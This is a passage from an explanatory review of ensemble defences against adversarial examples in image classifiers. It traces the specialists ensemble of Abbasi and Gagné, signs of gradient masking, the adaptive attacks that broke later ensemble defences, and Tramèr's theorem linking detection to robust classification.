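| CIFAR-10, I-FGS | 93.93 | 45.78 | 34.20 |

The specialists ensemble has the lowest fooling rate in every row, which the researchers attribute to its diversity. But on MNIST, I-FGS fooled it only 13.63% of the time, while the single-step FGS fooled it 45.15% of the time. I-FGS took ten steps of 0.02, so it could change each pixel by up to 0.2 in total, the same as FGS. Because I-FGS can adjust its direction after each step, it should have fooled the ensemble at least as often as FGS did.

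Carlini, one of the researchers who broke the specialists ensemble, later helped to explain why such a result is suspicious. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) listed warning signs of gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients. The network may still have adversarial examples close to every image, but an attack that follows the gradients cannot find them. One sign is a single-step attack that beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck at a point where no small step helps, so its low success rate reflects a failed search rather than a robust defence. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

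Another of their signs is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one, since an attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can. The specialists ensemble shows this sign on MNIST, where DeepFool examples made on another network fooled it 54.24% of the time, more often than any of the three white-box attacks did. The attacks may have changed the images by different amounts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

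The table alone is not enough to diagnose gradient masking, for two reasons. First, the single network and the plain ensemble also resisted I-FGS better than FGS on MNIST, although neither had a defence that could mask gradients. Second, Abbasi and colleagues ran FGS for two iterations. If each iteration moved the pixels by the full 0.2, FGS had up to twice the budget of I-FGS, which could explain some of the reversal. Still, switching from FGS to I-FGS reduced the attack's success rate by 70% for the specialists ensemble, compared with 26% for the single network and 32% for the plain ensemble. The specialists ensemble shows no reversal on CIFAR-10, where the two rates are nearly equal.

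The absence of these signs would not have ruled out gradient masking either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had come to treat the signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of gradient masking do not show them.

I-FGS may also have failed because it pushes an image away from its true class without aiming at any other, so it can break the vote for the right answer without building a unanimous vote for a wrong one. The ensemble then rejects the image, and the attack counts as a failure. The attack by He and colleagues aimed at a single class and succeeded on essentially every image. Its average distortion was at most 3.87, whereas changing every pixel by 0.2 can produce a distortion of 5.6 on the same scale. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the attack could change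 individual pixels by more than 0.2. Even so, its success makes 13.63% a doubtful measure of the ensemble's robustness to an attacker with full access.

### The reply to the attack

In their 2020 paper, Abbasi and colleagues responded to He and colleagues with a grey-box test. They trained a second ensemble of 20 specialists and a generalist, and used CW to turn 100 random MNIST images into adversarial examples against it. When they gave these examples to the original ensemble, it rejected 74. Some of the 26 it accepted were so distorted that a person might misread them too, and the researchers argue that such images are not really adversarial examples.

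This is useful evidence about an attacker who knows the design but cannot obtain the weights. The 26% rate is close to the 24% that CW achieved on MNIST from an ordinary network, so knowing the design seems to have helped little. But with only 100 and 200 examples, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The grey-box experiment does not show that the defence withstands the original attack, because Warren He and colleagues had access to the networks they were attacking, and Abbasi and colleagues did not repeat that test. Their paper cites the earlier work as the model for this experiment but does not mention that the attack succeeded on every image. The 26 accepted examples also confirm that the networks in a specialists ensemble can agree on a wrong class even when the attacker has never seen those networks.

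### Images from unfamiliar classes

Abbasi also tested whether the ensemble would reject images that belong to none of its classes. She tested the MNIST networks on NotMNIST, which contains pictures of the letters A to J, and the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs from 100 other classes.

The specialists ensemble rejected more of the letters at its threshold of 0.5 than the single network or the plain ensemble did at 0.9. On CIFAR-100 the order changed: the specialists ensemble rejected about 78% of the images, and the plain ensemble about 91%. The plain ensemble had also mishandled fewer clean CIFAR-10 images in the black-box tests, so its higher rejection rate does not appear to come from refusing more of everything. (The thesis labels the MNIST ensemble in this test as having 19 networks, not 21. Dropping one duplicated pair of specialists would account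 for the difference.)

Abbasi and Gagné's 2017 paper had also received some early notice because of the link between adversarial examples and unfamiliar images. That year, an anonymous reviewer for NIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, listed it among the related work missing from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017), which proposed estimating uncertainty with ensembles of randomly initialised networks. The reviewer described adversarial examples as a hard case of inputs from outside the training distribution. Abbasi's plain ensemble is a simple version of the method under review, and on CIFAR-100 it rejected unfamiliar images better than her specialists did.

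## How later research treated diversity and rejection

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner, 2024) credits Abbasi and Gagné with the first attempt to make image classification more robust by combining models. Many other ensembles followed, and they differ mainly in what their designers vary between the members.

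Most of the later ensembles have to classify every image, so researchers report their robust accuracy, the share of images that the ensemble still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Robust accuracy is not comparable with Abbasi's risk rates, which also count rejecting an attack as a success.

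### Measuring diversity

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, collect several measures of diversity. One of them, the Q statistic, compares two networks on the same images:

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

N₁₁ is the number of images that both networks classify correctly, N₀₀ the number that both get wrong, N₁₀ the number that only the first gets right, and N₀₁ the number that only the second gets right. Q ranges from −1 to 1, and lower values mean more diversity.

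The two specialists from one row of the fooling matrix have no class in common, so they can never both be right. N₁₁ is therefore zero and Q is −1, the most diverse score possible. Q would be −1 even if both networks were very easy to fool, so a measure based only on whether each answer is right is of little use for judging this ensemble's robustness. An attacker needs the members to agree on a wrong class, so a more useful measure would be based on which wrong answers they give.

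### Spreading out the wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, defined diversity in this way. All their members learn all the classes, and each should give the true class the highest probability. Their method sets that probability aside, scales each member's remaining probabilities into a vector of length 1, and places the vectors side by side in a matrix M. The diversity is then

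det(MᵀM)

which is the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 0 if two members divide their remaining probability in the same way, and 1 if all the vectors are perpendicular. Probabilities cannot be negative, so perpendicular vectors cannot share a wrong class. For a picture of a cat, one member might lean towards "dog", another towards "frog" and a third towards "deer". The specialists ensemble pursues a similar aim more crudely, by leaving some classes out of a member's training altogether.

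Training rewards the logarithm of this diversity and the entropy of the ensemble's average output, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity reward has no effect without the entropy term, because the best solution then gives the true class a probability of 1 and leaves no probability for the wrong classes.

Pang and colleagues' method failed under independent testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke or badly weakened thirteen published defences, three of them ensembles. Pang and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, a third of the usual limit, but their iterative attacks used only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced the accuracy to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack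 and then adding a different one, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, reduced it to 0%.

The diversity reward acts on the members' answers to the training images. It does not directly control their answers to the altered images produced during an attack, where the members may come to favour the same wrong class. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also reported a sign of gradient masking in Pang's method. At ε = 0.02, an ensemble of eight networks kept 4.9% accuracy against a white-box attack but only 0.4% against transferred examples.

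### Setting the gradients against one another

Abbasi and colleagues expected specialists to have gradients that point in different directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained for this property directly. They measured the cosine of the angle between two members' gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Their training penalty covers every pair of members a and b:

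log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b))

Five gradients cannot all fully oppose one another, as two can. The lowest cosine that every pair among five can share is −1/4, and five gradients of equal length in that arrangement add up to zero. An attacker who follows the ensemble's average loss then has no direction to start in. This holds only at the image where the gradients cancel. They may line up again a short step away, and many attacks begin from a random nearby point. According to *LOTOS* (2024), researchers argued in 2021 that misaligned gradients are not enough, and that they must also change slowly from one point to the next.

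Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only black-box attacks, though their attacker knew the architecture and the training data and built a separate ensemble of five networks. With one standard architecture on CIFAR-10, their diversity training raised accuracy under the most damaging attack from 8.6% to 50.0% at ε = 0.03, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%. Training on adversarial examples made on other networks did better, reaching 66.5% against the same attack and losing only one percentage point on clean images. The two methods together reached 74.1%.

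Yang and colleagues found that under white-box attacks, the accuracy of ensembles trained by Kariyappa and Qureshi's method fell to zero as the attacks were allowed to change the input more. The method Yang's group proposed, which trains each member to rely on different non-robust features, lost accuracy more slowly but ended at 0.1% or less. Combined with adversarial training, it ended at 3.1% to 5.5%.

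### Giving each member a different task

Verma and Swami's 2019 defence is the most similar of the thirteen to the specialists ensemble. Each of its networks sorts all the classes into two groups, with a different random grouping for each network. One network might separate cats, trucks and ships from everything else, for example. Each class then has its own pattern of outputs across the networks, and the ensemble picks the class whose pattern is closest to the outputs it gets. Like Gagné and Abbasi, Verma and Swami hoped that networks with different tasks would not make mistakes on the same adversarial example.

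Verma and Swami reported that their ensemble kept nearly 40% accuracy even against perturbations of size ε = 0.5. At that size, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than chance. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a clear sign of gradient masking and traced it to numerically unstable steps in the way the code combined the members' outputs. They removed those steps, aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, and tried five random starting points for each. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 5%.

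They also ask the reader, as an exercise, whether this ensemble would be more robust if it accepted an image only when every member's answer fitted the pattern, which is almost the specialists' voting rule. They give no answer, but the attack by He and colleagues had already produced unanimous wrong votes among specialists.

Two other defences train an ensemble's members to disagree, rather than relying on different tasks to produce disagreement. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) trains the members to match the correct labels on ordinary images and to disagree with one another on inputs from outside the training distribution. The ensemble then treats low agreement as a sign of an attack. *n-ML*, by Sharif and colleagues (2019), trains the members to classify adversarial examples differently, so that no wrong class receives enough votes. The idea comes from n-version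 programming, in which several independently written programs perform the same task and vote on the result.

This addresses the gap in Abbasi and Gagné's argument, which is that a specialist has no particular reason to avoid the other specialists' mistakes. But training on adversarial examples brings back the coverage problem that made Abbasi and Gagné avoid it.

### Trusting one expert at a time

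*Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the vote with the prediction of a single network. Each network has a second output that estimates the probability the network has given to the true class. In training, each adversarial example goes mainly to the network that already handles it best, which leaves the others free to cover different weaknesses. For a new image, the ensemble uses the prediction of the network with the highest estimate.

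Relying on one chosen network could never do worse than a majority vote if the choice were always right, because a correct majority contains at least one correct network. But choosing the right network for certain requires knowing the right answer. An attacker can succeed by making one mistaken network look the most reliable, whereas a false vote among the specialists requires 11 mistaken networks.

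Cui and colleagues reported 47.8% robust accuracy for their method on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, compared with 40.8% for Pang's. Their own adaptive attack, which targeted both outputs, reduced their method's accuracy to 45.6%. All the ensembles compared used adversarial training, so the result concerns what a good combination can add to that training. The comparison does not include an adversarially trained network on its own, which makes it hard to tell how much the combination contributed.

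Pavlitska and colleagues tested a related design, a mixture of experts, in which a small additional network sets the weight of each expert. Their networks label every pixel of a traffic scene, with one expert for city streets and one for highways. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, in percent. At ε = 0.05, their most robust mixture fell from 44.26 to 13.01 under FGS and to 2.78 under a ten-step attack. A single network fell from 39.44 to 8.27 and 1.04 under the same attacks. The mixture scored higher both times, but neither system was of much use after ten steps. When the attacker had to use one fixed pattern for all images, the single network did better, scoring 3.60 against the mixture's 1.10.

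### Whether rejecting is easier than classifying

Most of these ensembles left out the other half of Abbasi and Gagné's idea, the option of rejecting an input instead of classifying it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors and bypassed them all, even though detecting an attack seems easier than classifying the altered input correctly. Many of the detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know about them.

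Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls a detector robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right class or rejects it. A robust classifier must give the right class for every altered version within the distance. He proved that any detector that fails on a share β of images at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that fails on at most β at distance ε/2.

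If the detector accepts an image, the constructed classifier gives the same answer as the detector. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and gives that image's class. With the specialists ensemble, the classifier would search around a rejected image for one on which the 11 relevant networks agree.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a picture of a cat at distance ε, and an attacker alters the picture by at most ε/2. The search will find an image within ε/2 of the altered picture that the detector accepts, because the clean picture is one. Any image it finds is within ε of the clean picture, and within that distance the detector accepts only images that it classifies as "cat". The classifier therefore answers "cat".

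Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 yields a detector robust at distance ε. This detector rejects an image whenever it finds a differently classified one within ε/2. It also rejects some clean images, so its accuracy on them can fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

For a neural network, the search in either construction is generally too slow to run, so a good detector does not provide a usable classifier. Tramèr argues that the connection is still informative, because researchers know of no way to gain robustness by using more computation on each image. More training data does seem to help, but the constructions need no extra data. This argument is a judgement about current methods and not part of the proof. The theorem also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which excludes attacks that paste a patch over part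 of a picture.

Tramèr's definition counts every rejected clean image as a failure, so the theorem does not rule out a detector that rejects many clean images but is still useful where those rejections do little harm. This limit matters more for the specialists ensemble than the previous one.

The option to reject should let a defence that seldom rejects clean images withstand attacks about twice as large as it could otherwise. Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the best classifier of 2021 reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, so he suspected faulty tests rather than a breakthrough.

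Defences with a mathematical guarantee are a better test of the factor of two, because later attacks can't break them. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at ε = 4/255, and one such detector had 37% at ε = 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

The theorem makes no assumption about how a detector works, so its link between detecting and classifying also applies to the later approach in Abbasi's thesis. That approach uses one network instead of 21 and trains it on unrelated images to learn an extra "none of these" class.

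### Ensembles and adversarial training since 2023

Researchers still disagree about whether combining networks adds any robustness. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) observes that the belief that it does rested mostly on experiments, and offers a theorem that supports it under certain assumptions about the networks. *CARE* (2024), a study of ensembles in security applications, lists the specialists ensemble among the proposed defences and concludes that the question is open.

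A prominent recent attempt is "Ensemble everything everywhere", which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It uses only one network, which receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers serve as the ensemble's members. The vote is designed so that one or two fooled layers cannot decide the result. It first subtracts each layer's top score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts from each class the highest score that any layer gives it. The class with the best third-highest score wins, which is a milder version of the unanimity required in the specialist ensemble.

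Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported up to 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 without adversarial training, close to the best results of the time. When an attacker started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", the result had visible cat-like features. This also counted in the defence's favour, because it tends to happen with networks that really are robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system with the published code and measured 61.8% with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Their adaptive attack reduced this to 11%. The main step was to replace the vote with a simple average, make adversarial examples against that easier system, and transfer them to the real one. They also averaged the gradients over many runs to cancel the effect of the random noise. The complicated vote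 had masked the gradients without making the network much more robust. (In a first version of the paper, a bug had let the attack make changes up to ten times too large. Fort found the mistake, and the 11% comes from the corrected attack, on 100 test images.)

Zhang and colleagues cite Abbasi and Gagné's 2017 paper as an earlier attempt to gain robustness from many predictors. They write that defences supported only by experiments have all been broken, except those based on adversarial training. Tramèr put the accuracy of the best network adversarially trained without extra images, as of 2021, at about 79% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255.

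The other approaches that have lasted come with a mathematical guarantee, and one of them, randomized smoothing, relies on a vote. A single network trained on noisy images classifies perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each new image, and the most common answer is the prediction. The copies differ only in their random noise. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image can shift each class's share of the votes only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large enough majority.
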